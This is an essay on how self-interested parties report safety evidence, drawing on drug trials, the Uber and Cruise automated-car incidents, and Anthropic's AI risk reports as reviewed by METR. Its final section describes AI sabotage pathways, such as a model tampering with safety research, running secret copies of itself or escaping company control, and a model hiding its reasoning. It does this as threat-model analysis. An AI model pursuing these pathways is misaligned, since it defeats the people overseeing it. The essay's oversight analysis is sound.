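The dispute over the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) shows that two reports of the same trials can differ widely even on deaths, which need no adjudication. Its maker, Merck, ran trials to see whether the drug could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal (2008), in *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease or Cognitive Impairment*, used documents from lawsuits against the company to compare its internal analyses with what it gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

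In April 2001, Merck's own staff pooled two of the trials and counted every death among all patients assigned to either group. They found 34 deaths among 1,069 patients on rofecoxib and 12 among 1,078 on a placebo, a hazard ratio of about 3. In July, the company sent the FDA an analysis that counted only deaths that occurred while patients were taking their tablets or shortly afterwards. It showed 29 deaths on rofecoxib and 17 on the placebo.

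| Analysis | Deaths on rofecoxib | Deaths on placebo | Ratio of death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal, everyone assigned (April 2001) | 34 of 1,069 (3.2%) | 12 of 1,078 (1.1%) | 2.9 |
| Sent to the FDA, on treatment (July 2001) | 29 of 1,067 (2.7%) | 17 of 1,075 (1.6%) | 1.7 |

Counting only deaths that occur during treatment can hide harm, because a patient may get ill from the drug, stop taking it, and die a few weeks later. But the two rows must also cover somewhat different data, since leaving out deaths could not have raised the placebo total from 12 to 17.

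Psaty and Kronmal report that Merck did not promptly give the FDA its internal mortality analyses or publish them. Both had consulted for people suing Merck, so they had a stake of their own, and the company rejected their criticism. Documents can show what Merck's staff had calculated, but not whether they sincerely thought the on-treatment figures were the right ones to send.

On these figures, the insiders were skilled and candid among themselves, and they did the more worrying analysis early. The problem arose after the scoring, when somebody chose which analysis the regulator would see, so a blinded assessor would have changed nothing. An outsider with the patient-level data and the right to analyse it would have helped.

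### Rosiglitazone: a suspect result that held up

In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia) and found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher among patients who took it. The maker, GlaxoSmithKline, cited RECORD, its own trial of 4,447 patients, which found no overall increase in cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions.

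Critics had good reason to be suspicious of the RECORD trial. Its patients and doctors knew who was taking rosiglitazone. A blinded committee judged the events, but it relied on those doctors to report them. An FDA reviewer who checked patient files in 2010 reported mistakes that mostly favoured the drug. That year the FDA restricted the drug's use and required the company to commission a new, independent adjudication.

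A team at the Duke Clinical Research Institute re-judged the deaths, heart attacks and strokes without knowing which treatment each patient had received. Mahaffey and colleagues (2013), in *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial*, reported a hazard ratio of 0.95 for the three combined, compared with 0.93 originally. For heart attacks alone, the new ratio was 1.13 and the original was 1.14. The FDA lifted most of the restrictions later that year.

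A company with billions of dollars at stake ran a trial that was clearly open to bias, and independent judges reached almost the same numbers. Anyone who dismissed the result because of who produced it would have been wrong about the scoring.

The drug might still have raised the risk of heart attacks. The new interval for heart attacks ran from 0.80 to 1.59, which includes the 43% increase that had started the dispute. The Duke team also worked mainly from records collected by the original, unblinded doctors, so it could not fully recover events that nobody had noted. GlaxoSmithKline paid for the work, but the regulator had ordered it and the field was watching closely.

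### Data monitoring committees

Adjudicators see one event at a time, so they usually can't tell whether a drug is killing people until someone totals the events in each group. In large trials, this is done by a data monitoring committee, a small panel of doctors and statisticians who review the accumulating results while the trial is still running. The FDA issued guidance on how these committees should work in 2006 and published a draft replacement in February 2024. They are also covered by ICH E6(R3), the international guideline on good clinical practice that regulators and industry agreed on in January 2025.

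The committee usually sees results by treatment group and knows which group is which. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which covers trial protocols, notes that blinding the committee's members is generally discouraged. The advice for outcome assessors is the opposite, which makes sense because an assessor can score a wound by looking only at the patient, while the committee needs to know which group is getting the drug to weigh its harms against its benefits.

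The sponsor should not see how the treatment groups compare while the trial is running. A statistician outside the team that runs the trial prepares the confidential report, and the monitoring committee discusses it in a closed session. Company staff may attend only an open session on matters such as recruitment and missing data. A sponsor that knew its drug was doing worse could change the main outcome or the size of the trial to improve the drug's chances, and doctors who heard a rumour of success might stop enrolling patients in the comparison group. These rules keep the results from people with a stake in them, whereas in most AI testing the people with a stake see the results.

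The committee recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial, but the sponsor usually decides. Regulators and ethics committees can also intervene. A sponsor that ignores a safety warning takes a large legal risk, so the recommendation has more force than its formal status suggests.

Sponsors generally choose and pay the committee members. In its 2006 guidance, the FDA acknowledges that committees are therefore rarely independent in every respect. It advises against members who have a financial interest in the result, such as shares in the company, or who are treating patients in the trial. It also warns about members with strong views on the merits of the treatment, a source of bias that most conflict-of-interest rules leave out. A fee for attending meetings is acceptable because it doesn't depend on how the trial turns out. But a member who hopes for a place on the next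 committee has some reason to avoid challenging the sponsor, like the agents in the E-Settle experiment who hoped for future business.

#### How the arrangement has failed

The simplest failure is for a trial to have no safety monitoring committee. Psaty and Kronmal report that when the FDA raised questions about deaths in the rofecoxib trials in December 2001, Merck disclosed that one ongoing trial had no such committee.

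An earlier rofecoxib trial, VIGOR, did have a safety committee. Its members saw more heart problems on rofecoxib than on the comparison drug, naproxen, and let the trial continue. *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (Krumholz and colleagues, 2007) reports that the family of the committee's chair owned more than $70,000 of Merck shares, and that Merck gave the chair a consulting contract shortly before the trial ended. The decision may have been defensible, since naproxen might have been protecting the heart, but the shares and the contract make it hard to trust.

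Secrecy can also break down. Orexigen was testing whether its obesity drug, a combination of naltrexone and bupropion, was safe for the heart. Regulators had approved the drug partly on an early analysis, in which 35 patients on the drug and 59 on a placebo had had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes. In March 2015, with the trial far from finished, the company made these figures public through a patent. By the halfway point, the totals were 90 and 102, as Nissen and colleagues reported in 2016, which means that 55 of the events after the early analysis were in the drug group and 43 in the placebo group. The apparent protection had probably been luck, but by then the trial's leaders had ended it early, leaving it unclear whether the drug was safe for the heart.

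A committee can do more if it answers to someone besides the sponsor. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine was 79% effective in a large US trial. The trial's monitoring board, which a US government institute oversaw, had seen more recent data and told both the company and the institute that the announcement might be based on outdated information. The institute made the concern public within a day, and AstraZeneca revised the figure to 76% that same week.

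## Road tests of automated vehicles supervised and reported by their makers

When an automated car hits someone on a public road, investigators usually have recordings of the event within days, so they can compare what the maker's staff saw, did and reported with what happened. This is harder in a drug trial, where harm can take years to appear and doctors may still argue about its cause. But road tests are case studies, and nobody randomly assigned who had a stake in the outcome, so they show how a failure happened better than how often such failures occur.

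### Uber's fatal test drive

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own automated driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents but cannot make rules, reconstructed the drive from the car's recordings. The timings below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

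| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | None, at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | None |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, at first standing still and then moving along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
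| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | Emergency detected, braking held back for one second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | Audible alert, plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | Operator turns the wheel |
| 0 | | Impact at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was walking across the road. It also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber knew about this hazard. The company used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for such pedestrians, and operators told the investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing this way.

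Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that weren't there. When a hazard called for hard braking, the software waited in case the danger passed or the operator took over. If the car still couldn't avoid a collision after that second, it slowed only gently. In the threshold model's terms, the engineers had raised the software's alarm threshold to reduce false alarms and relied on the operator to catch the misses. But the software gave her no signal when the delay began, and the alert sounded a fifth of a second before impact.

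Uber disabled the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving. The companies' technical reasons were that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. With the factory system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

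### The operator and her employer

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had put at the bottom of the centre console. She looked down towards that spot for 34% of the time the car was moving, and glanced there 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

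The board said the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the system. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures to keep them attentive, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

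Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, and the other sat in the passenger seat and logged unusual events on a laptop. Uber merged the jobs after installing a tablet that made logging simpler, and told the board that using one operator per car let it run more test cars. The operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet. Uber encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, but an operator driving alone had no colleague in the car to see what she was doing.

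The car had a camera pointed at her, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these reviews caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report*, Uber's policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a test car, but nine of the 18 kept their jobs after retraining. Finding 18 violations in so few checks should have suggested there were many more. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, based on Uber's assessment of her professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

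Uber's testing division had a technical team for system safety, but no separate department for the safety of its road operations and no formal safety plan. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also the safety manager.

### How much a stake explains

People who supervise a machine that rarely fails tend to stop watching it closely, a tendency researchers call automation complacency. The NTSB cites evidence of it from air traffic control, simulated industrial plants and the grounding of a passenger ship. Studies also find that people are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, so making an automated system more reliable can make its human supervisor more likely to miss the failures that still occur.

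People seem to become complacent about automation even when they have no stake in the project. *Highly Automated Vehicles* (Sumwalt, 2019), the NTSB chairman's testimony to the US Senate, describes four crashes between 2016 and 2019 in which a Tesla was running Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed but needs constant supervision. Three were fatal. In two of the four, the board had already concluded that the driver was inattentive and relied too much on the automation. Private owners have no launch date to meet and have good reason to avoid a crash, but some of them stopped paying attention too.

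After the first of these crashes, the board asked carmakers to prevent drivers from using such systems on roads they weren't designed for. Five manufacturers described steps they were taking, but Tesla replied that these limits did not apply to Autopilot because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it. This leaves a safety decision to the driver, whose attention the automation is likely to weaken.

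Uber's operator did not help the project by watching television. In the threshold model, her problem was low sensitivity. She had little evidence to judge because she wasn't looking, so a lower alarm threshold would not have helped. She had completed the same route 73 times without incident, and an observer employed by the state might have become just as inattentive after doing the same.

A stake in the tests more plausibly explains the decisions of Uber's managers. The person responsible for keeping the cars on the road also had to judge whether they should be there, and having one operator per car allowed the company to test more. But the board didn't establish why the managers made those decisions. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, suggested in a separate statement that they too had become complacent because the tests were going so well. Such complacency is hard to distinguish from motivated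 reasoning, since managers who want to expand a programme may also be quicker to accept signs that it is going well.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, with a new safety department and two people in each car. A camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber had also solved the radar problem by changing the frequency of its own radars, so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. None of these changes needed a scientific breakthrough, and Uber could probably have made many of them earlier if safety had been a higher priority. But Uber also learned from the crash, so the improvement can't be attributed to incentives alone.

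### What became of the recommendations

The board criticized mainly the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. NHTSA invited developers to publish assessments of their own safety but did not require or evaluate them. Sixteen companies had submitted one by late 2019, while California alone had issued 62 permits for testing with an operator in the car. An NTSB investigator said some of the assessments "read like marketing brochures", as The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019) reported. The board asked NHTSA to make the assessments compulsory and to judge whether each developer's safeguards were good enough.

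NHTSA (2020) declined in a letter the following March, saying that it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest way to improve transparency and safety. The lack of agreed measures was a reasonable objection, but waiting for consensus let the companies influence when anyone would start judging them. The NTSB repeated its request in *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021).

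The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* shows that the board closed its recommendation to the national association of state vehicle administrators in December 2020. The board had also recommended that Uber finish setting up a full safety management system, and it closed that recommendation in April 2024, after another developer had bought the division. The document lists no closing date for the recommendations to NHTSA or those made directly to Arizona.

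IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Arizona set up a committee to oversee self-driving vehicles in 2015, but that it met only twice. A committee representative told investigators that the committee thought many other states' laws stifled innovation without making testing much safer. Neither the committee nor the state's transport and public safety departments had collected any safety information from the developers. Arizona's overseers were independent of Uber, but this made little difference because they had almost no information.

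### Cruise and the pedestrian under the car

Nobody at Uber noticed the danger in time. Staff at Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, worked out what had happened within hours but did not clearly tell the regulators.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran her over and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

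Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what the company had told officials. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents. Cruise (2024) filed the resulting report with the California Public Utilities Commission, a state regulator, and it gives an unusually detailed timeline of who knew what:

- **3:45 a.m.** A director posted in the company's emergency chat channel that the car had moved after the collision with the woman apparently beneath it.
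- **6:00 a.m.** More than 100 people joined a crisis meeting that discussed the dragging.
- **6:45 a.m.** Senior leaders discussed the dragging and decided not to add it to the company's public statement.
- **9:05 a.m.** Staff prepared to brief NHTSA. Notes from the meeting record a company lawyer's view that the car's movement was the "biggest issue candidly".
- **10:30 a.m.** They met NHTSA and did not mention the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but a poor internet connection kept interrupting the picture.

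That afternoon Cruise sent NHTSA a written report that was supposed to describe what happened after the crash, but it left out the dragging. Cruise left it out again in another report ten days after the crash.

Reporters had at first wrongly blamed the Cruise car for the first collision, and executives were preoccupied with correcting them. They showed journalists a video that ended when the woman landed in front of the car. Hours after senior leaders had learned of the dragging, the communications team was still telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The video was genuine, and the human driver had caused the first collision, but the video and the false statement together gave journalists a misleading account.

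There is also evidence against a deliberate cover-up. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, which would have been strange if it had hoped to hide the dragging. Employees said they had fully discussed the dragging with San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials. The staff who briefed regulators said they had planned to play the video without commentary and then answer questions.

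Cruise's engineers seem to have been candid inside the company. They analysed the car's movements and asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the evidence did not justify this, given the fleet's overall record. Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case", an extremely rare event. As with Merck's analyses of deaths on rofecoxib, insiders found the worrying result early, and the failures came when managers decided how to respond and what to tell outsiders.

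### Two verdicts on the same conduct

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise's leaders or employees had intended to mislead regulators.

In November 2024, Cruise admitted providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. The company agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000, and prosecutors deferred the charge for three years on condition that it kept to the agreement.

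California's regulators began penalizing Cruise sooner. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permit for driverless cars on 24 October 2023, three weeks after the crash, and said the company had not told it about the dragging. In the separate case before the Public Utilities Commission, Cruise faced a possible fine of $1.5 million and offered $75,000 instead, Fortune (2024) reported.

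The law firm's client, Cruise, had a lot to lose, and the firm interviewed none of the regulators who felt misled. In AI testing terms, this was a second-party review. The review still uncovered much that embarrassed Cruise, and prosecutors gave the company credit for the thorough investigation and for publishing it. The firm was more lenient than the prosecutors mainly about intent, which takes more interpretation to establish than times and messages do. Companies sometimes admit a charge to end a case, so Cruise's admission doesn't prove that the firm was wrong about what individual employees intended.

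### Disengagement reports

Serious crashes are rare, so regulators have looked for more frequent events that might reveal problems earlier. California requires companies that test automated cars with an operator on board to report each year how often the automated system disengaged, either because the operator took control or because the system switched itself off. A low rate seems to indicate a capable car.

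The builder has a lot of influence over this number. The NTSB, citing work by the engineers Philip Koopman and Beth Osyk, notes that a developer could reduce its count by making the system stay on when it would previously have handed over control. The developer's published record would then improve even though the car was operating closer to its limits. A more careful developer, whose system disengaged whenever one of several safeguards failed, would look worse. Operators who know the company will publish the count also have a reason to wait a little longer before intervening.

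The drive in Tempe shows how little a count of disengagements can reveal. Arizona did not require companies to report them, but Uber's records contain two from that trip. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she took over without incident. She then disengaged it herself by turning the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. If she had been watching the road and had braked three seconds earlier, Herzberg might have lived, but the records would still have contained two disengagements.

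California introduced its testing rules in 2014 and extended them in 2018 to cars with nobody inside. Companies must test such cars extensively in controlled conditions before road tests, and must monitor them remotely during those tests. Disengagements are a less useful measure for these cars because no operator is on board to take over.

### Counting crashes and miles

Crash rates depend on which crashes one counts. In the 18 months or so before Herzberg's death, Uber's cars were involved in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them, including 25 rear-end collisions. The Uber car hit something in two, and a passer-by vandalised it in the other two. Uber and a critic could therefore have truthfully cited very different totals, from the two incidents in which its cars hit something to all 37.

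Neither number is enough to establish how safe the cars were. The total includes the vandalism, and the count of collisions the cars caused leaves out those where a car brakes unexpectedly and is hit from behind. Uber's engineers worried about this kind of false-alarm braking.

Which human drivers the cars are compared with matters just as much. Human crash rates often come from police reports, which miss many minor bumps that a test car's sensors would record, so comparing the two directly makes automated cars look worse than they are. National averages can make automated cars look better than they are, because those averages include driving in conditions that developers avoid. In Tempe, for example, Uber did not test on highways or in heavy rain or snow.

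Even a fair comparison needs a lot of miles. Cruise's accident was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving, but that record gave its managers much weaker evidence about this danger than one might assume from the mileage. If such injuries happen at random, one in five million miles is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one in about 0.9 million miles to one in about 200 million (the 95% confidence interval).

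Deaths are rarer still. Sumwalt reports 36,560 deaths on US roads in 2018. Americans drive a little over 3 trillion miles a year, which makes the rate roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 260 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that its death rate was no higher than the national rate.

Outsiders can choose misleading numbers too. A critic could get a misleading death rate for Uber's cars by picking the test route in Tempe because someone died there and ignoring all the miles that Uber drove elsewhere. The cars had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles, and one death in that distance is more than 150 times the national rate. Developers and their critics could make such choices harder by agreeing on the types of crash, the miles and the human benchmark before seeing the results, much as researchers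 register a clinical trial in advance.

### Which of the makers' claims held up

Outside tests supported some of the companies' evidence. Volvo had an obvious interest in showing that its braking system would have saved Herzberg, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, drove the same model at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In tests by Euro NCAP, Europe's car-safety rating programme, a related Volvo model avoided a crossing adult at speeds of up to 37 mph, somewhat slower than the car in Tempe was travelling.

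The NTSB also compared Uber's recordings of the car's movements with those from Volvo's separate equipment and found them consistent. Uber's other technical claim is weaker. The company ran a simulation in which its revised software detected Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. By then its engineers had studied the crash and knew what the software had to handle, so passing this test is weak evidence of how it would respond to other unexpected situations.

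Accounts that relied on people's descriptions were less reliable. Uber said managers spot-checked the camera recordings at random, but it could not document how often. The operator said her personal phone was in her bag and she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the records contradicted her. Cruise's statement that its car had stopped immediately was false, and its written report to NHTSA left out the most important fact about the car's behaviour.

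These are only a few cases, but they suggest that outside checks on a builder should start with the original recordings rather than the company's written summary, which may be the part of the evidence the company has had the most opportunity to shape.

### Outside review before a test begins

Investigators see the recordings only after a crash. A developer can involve outsiders earlier by writing a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its vehicle is safe enough. UL, a product-safety organisation, and the company Edge Case Research developed a standard for safety cases, UL 4600, which was close to approval when the NTSB published its findings on Tempe in November 2019. The standard covers risk analysis, the design process and checks that the automation works. But it focuses on finished vehicles that drive themselves without human supervision, and the NTSB did not expect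 it to give comprehensive guidance on testing prototypes. It would therefore have done little to stop Uber from sending out a prototype with one inattentive operator.

A safety case also has the same weakness as any other self-assessment if only the builder judges it. Pennsylvania provides some evidence of what happens when someone else reviews the developer's argument. In July 2018, partly in response to the crash in Tempe, the state's transport department published guidance asking developers to submit either their federal self-assessment or a plan for reducing the risks of testing. The department could not force them to comply, but all six companies testing in the state applied for a permit. It asked every one of them for more documents or a clearer explanation before approving its application.

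The department evidently questioned the plans instead of approving them automatically. Whether its questions made the tests safer is unknown, because the NTSB found no comprehensive study of whether any state's rules worked.

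## AI risk reports read by their authors and by outside reviewers

AI companies have begun to write something close to a safety case for their models. Anthropic calls its version a risk report. METR, an outside evaluator, has reviewed two of these reports and one section of a third, and published its conclusions. Anthropic's staff and METR judged the same models from much of the same evidence, so their disagreements are more informative than a comparison of separate tests would be.

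### What a risk report argues

A safety case usually argues that a system meets a level of safety fixed in advance. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) uses the weaker term "risk report" because it only describes how much risk its authors thought already existed. Other industries can base safety cases on decades of accident statistics, but AI has nothing comparable.

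The pilot report, published in October 2025, assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. Sabotage here means that a model, acting on its own, does something, such as tampering with safety research or copying itself out of the company's control, that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The report listed nine ways this could happen and defended three general claims: that the model was unreliable at long and complex tasks, that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during them, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

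For each of the nine pathways, they explained how these claims and the company's safeguards made disaster unlikely. The claims matter more for some pathways than others. A model that wanted to run secret copies of itself inside the company would have to get many steps right unnoticed, which an unreliable model would struggle to do, while leaking the company's secrets might take only one step. Anthropic (2025) named leaks as the pathway it was least able to rule out, but also the furthest from direct catastrophic harm.

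*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes a risk report that took about six months to produce and ran to some 60 pages. The report concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". It gave no percentage because the team didn't think anyone understood the pathways to harm well enough to agree on one. Most of the recent effort went into asking people what would happen if the model misbehaved, and who would notice.

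Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covered the company's models as a whole and four kinds of catastrophic risk: sabotage, automated research, and two involving chemical or biological weapons. The company expected to publish a new report every three to six months.

### How METR reviews a report

METR reads the unredacted report and some internal documents, and questions Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. It then rates each main claim on whether the report gives enough information, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with it. METR can therefore agree with a conclusion while finding the argument for it poor.

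METR grades each problem it finds in a risk report. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's conclusion. A significant issue adds real uncertainty but doesn't change the conclusion, and a critical issue would probably overturn it. In the three reviews discussed here, METR found no critical issues.

METR accepts no payment for this work, but companies give it access to their models and free usage, which also help with its own research and engineering. It would lose something if a company stopped cooperating, though much less than a paid contractor would.

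In a review of this kind, METR looks for weak steps in the company's own argument rather than estimating the risk from scratch. The company has already decided which dangers and which evidence come first.

### The survey of 16 staff

Anthropic reported that none of the 16 staff surveyed for its February verdict thought Opus 4.6 could do a junior researcher's job, though not all of them gave that answer at first.

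The survey asked whether, within three months, better scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven of the 16 staff said this was unlikely. Nearly a third gave a more worrying answer, with three saying it was likely and two saying the model could already do the job.

Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that it contacted all five of these people because several had given other answers that seemed to contradict their forecast. For example, they had said that the model was unlikely to manage week-long tasks even with human help, or that it barely improved their own productivity. According to the company, all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

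This is a reasonable explanation, and checking contradictory answers is good practice. But Anthropic followed up only the answers that implied higher risk. Suppose four of the 16 really thought the model could do the job, and a quarter of the people on each side misread the question and gave the opposite answer. Six people would then say it could, three of them by mistake. Questioning only those six would correct the three mistakes but miss the person who had wrongly answered "unlikely", so the final count would be three instead of four.

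The better Anthropic's explanation of the five worrying answers is, the more reason there is to doubt the 11 reassuring ones. If all five came from confusion or hasty thinking, the question was hard to answer well, and some of the reassuring answers may have had the same problem.

METR also considered whether a direct message from the people running the survey might push staff towards the safer answer. It saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

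#### The answer that was missing

One of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted the reply as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR (2026) treated this as a significant issue in its original review. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report, and dropped the point from a second version of the review that allowed for the correction.

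One answer out of 16 changes the numbers very little, but it does change the claim that nobody believed the model met the threshold. Readers without access to the survey could not check that claim.

#### What "unlikely" could mean

The most reassuring answer respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1 in 1,000 had to tick the same box as someone who put it at 45%, so even 16 sincere ticks could have come from people who were seriously worried. METR graded this problem as significant and suggested adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

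The survey's wording may have influenced the answers too. Its title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and staff read at the start that it was one of the main inputs for ruling a particular safety level in or out. (ASL-4 is Anthropic's AI Safety Level directly above the one that applied to Opus 4.6.) The most important question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this could lead people to understate what the model could do.

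However, a yes would have burdened the company less than the title suggests. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, a model that crossed this research threshold needed a certain standard of security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written argument about the risks of misaligned goals. Anthropic had promised to write that argument either way, to avoid relying on a difficult judgement about whether the model had crossed the threshold. That promise weakened the incentive to say no, though staff may not have had it in mind when they filled in the form.

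Anthropic had also set no pass mark in advance. The system card says only that a model over the threshold should receive "many affirmative responses" across most kinds of work. Because no rule defined "many", whether five out of 16 was enough depended on the follow-up conversations.

#### Who answered

Earlier surveys had concentrated on the staff who used the models most. This one deliberately included people from general research channels and maintenance roles, because Anthropic thought heavy users might have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, which would make the model look more capable than it is across the company. But Anthropic also acknowledged that people need a lot of experience with a model to judge it well.

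The case for asking insiders depends on their experience with the model. METR especially doubted that staff who had spent little time with a model could judge what it might do with better tools, and it asked Anthropic to report in future how much access respondents had and for how long. Staff's median estimate was that Opus 4.6 made them 100% more productive. This was lower than in previous surveys, but the trend is hard to interpret because different people answered.

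Sixteen people is also a small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random and all had meant no, up to 17% of the technical staff could still have disagreed with them (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

METR's last doubt about Anthropic's survey was whether people can judge how AI affects their own work at all. In one of METR's randomised trials on this, from 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had sped them up by about 20% when the tools had slowed them down by 19%. Those programmers overrated the AI, so this problem could have made the survey too alarming, while most of the other problems METR raised would have made it too reassuring.

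| Problem with the survey or how Anthropic reported it | METR's grade | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible answer was "below 50%" | Significant | Hides how much doubt lay behind a "no" |
| Staff may misjudge AI's effect on their work | Significant | Could go either way |
| One missing answer counted as a no | Significant | More reassuring |
| Follow-up only with the five who gave worrying answers | Minor | More reassuring |
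| Title and wording leaned towards ruling the danger out | Minor | More reassuring |
| Report left out that the survey asked only about "modest" improvements to scaffolding | Minor | More reassuring |
| Only 16 respondents | Minor | Could go either way |

Four of these seven problems made the model look safer and none clearly made it look more dangerous. A stake in the model's success would tend to produce this pattern, but it is weak evidence because METR was looking for places where the report understated the risk and had less reason to list places where the report overstated it. Anthropic also published the original split of 11, three and two in its system card, which it would not have done if it had wanted to hide those answers.

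### The right answer for the wrong reasons

METR also had two objections to the argument built on the survey. Anthropic had reasoned that if the model couldn't fully automate an entry-level researcher's job, the risk from automated research was low. METR was "uncertain" whether ruling out full automation was enough, because a model might do all the programming, run the experiments and analyse the results while people chose only the overall direction. Research could then speed up enormously, with many of the same dangers, before any job was fully automated.

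Anthropic had also used AI research as an early warning for other fields, assuming that models would automate it before, for example, dangerous biology. METR thought this was probably correct but wanted an explicit argument for it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It based its agreement on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of science.

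METR finished its review on 27 April, after more than two months of uneventful public use. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to release the model. METR's agreement is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's verdict was correct, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic was justified in reaching it in February.

Anthropic had more evidence than it published. It showed METR examples of the model's mistakes, results from a capability index and an analysis of how staff used the model, and METR said this made the risk look lower. Anthropic had also found real research tasks that Opus 4.6 failed but a junior researcher would have found straightforward. Some of the gap between the conclusion and the published evidence existed because Anthropic had not written down the evidence it had. METR still said it needed outside evidence to accept that the risk was "very low".

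The company's confidence also varied between documents. Its system card called the case that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and placed the model in a "gray zone". The summary of the Risk Report, published the same month, described the model as "far from" being able to fully automate research in key fields. Both statements can be true, because replacing one junior employee is easier than automating a whole field, but someone who read only the summary would have missed most of the doubt.

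The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic with no inside access, reached a similar split verdict in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He was dismayed that Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own employees, but thought the company was right to release the model under its existing safeguards.

### One report, three readers

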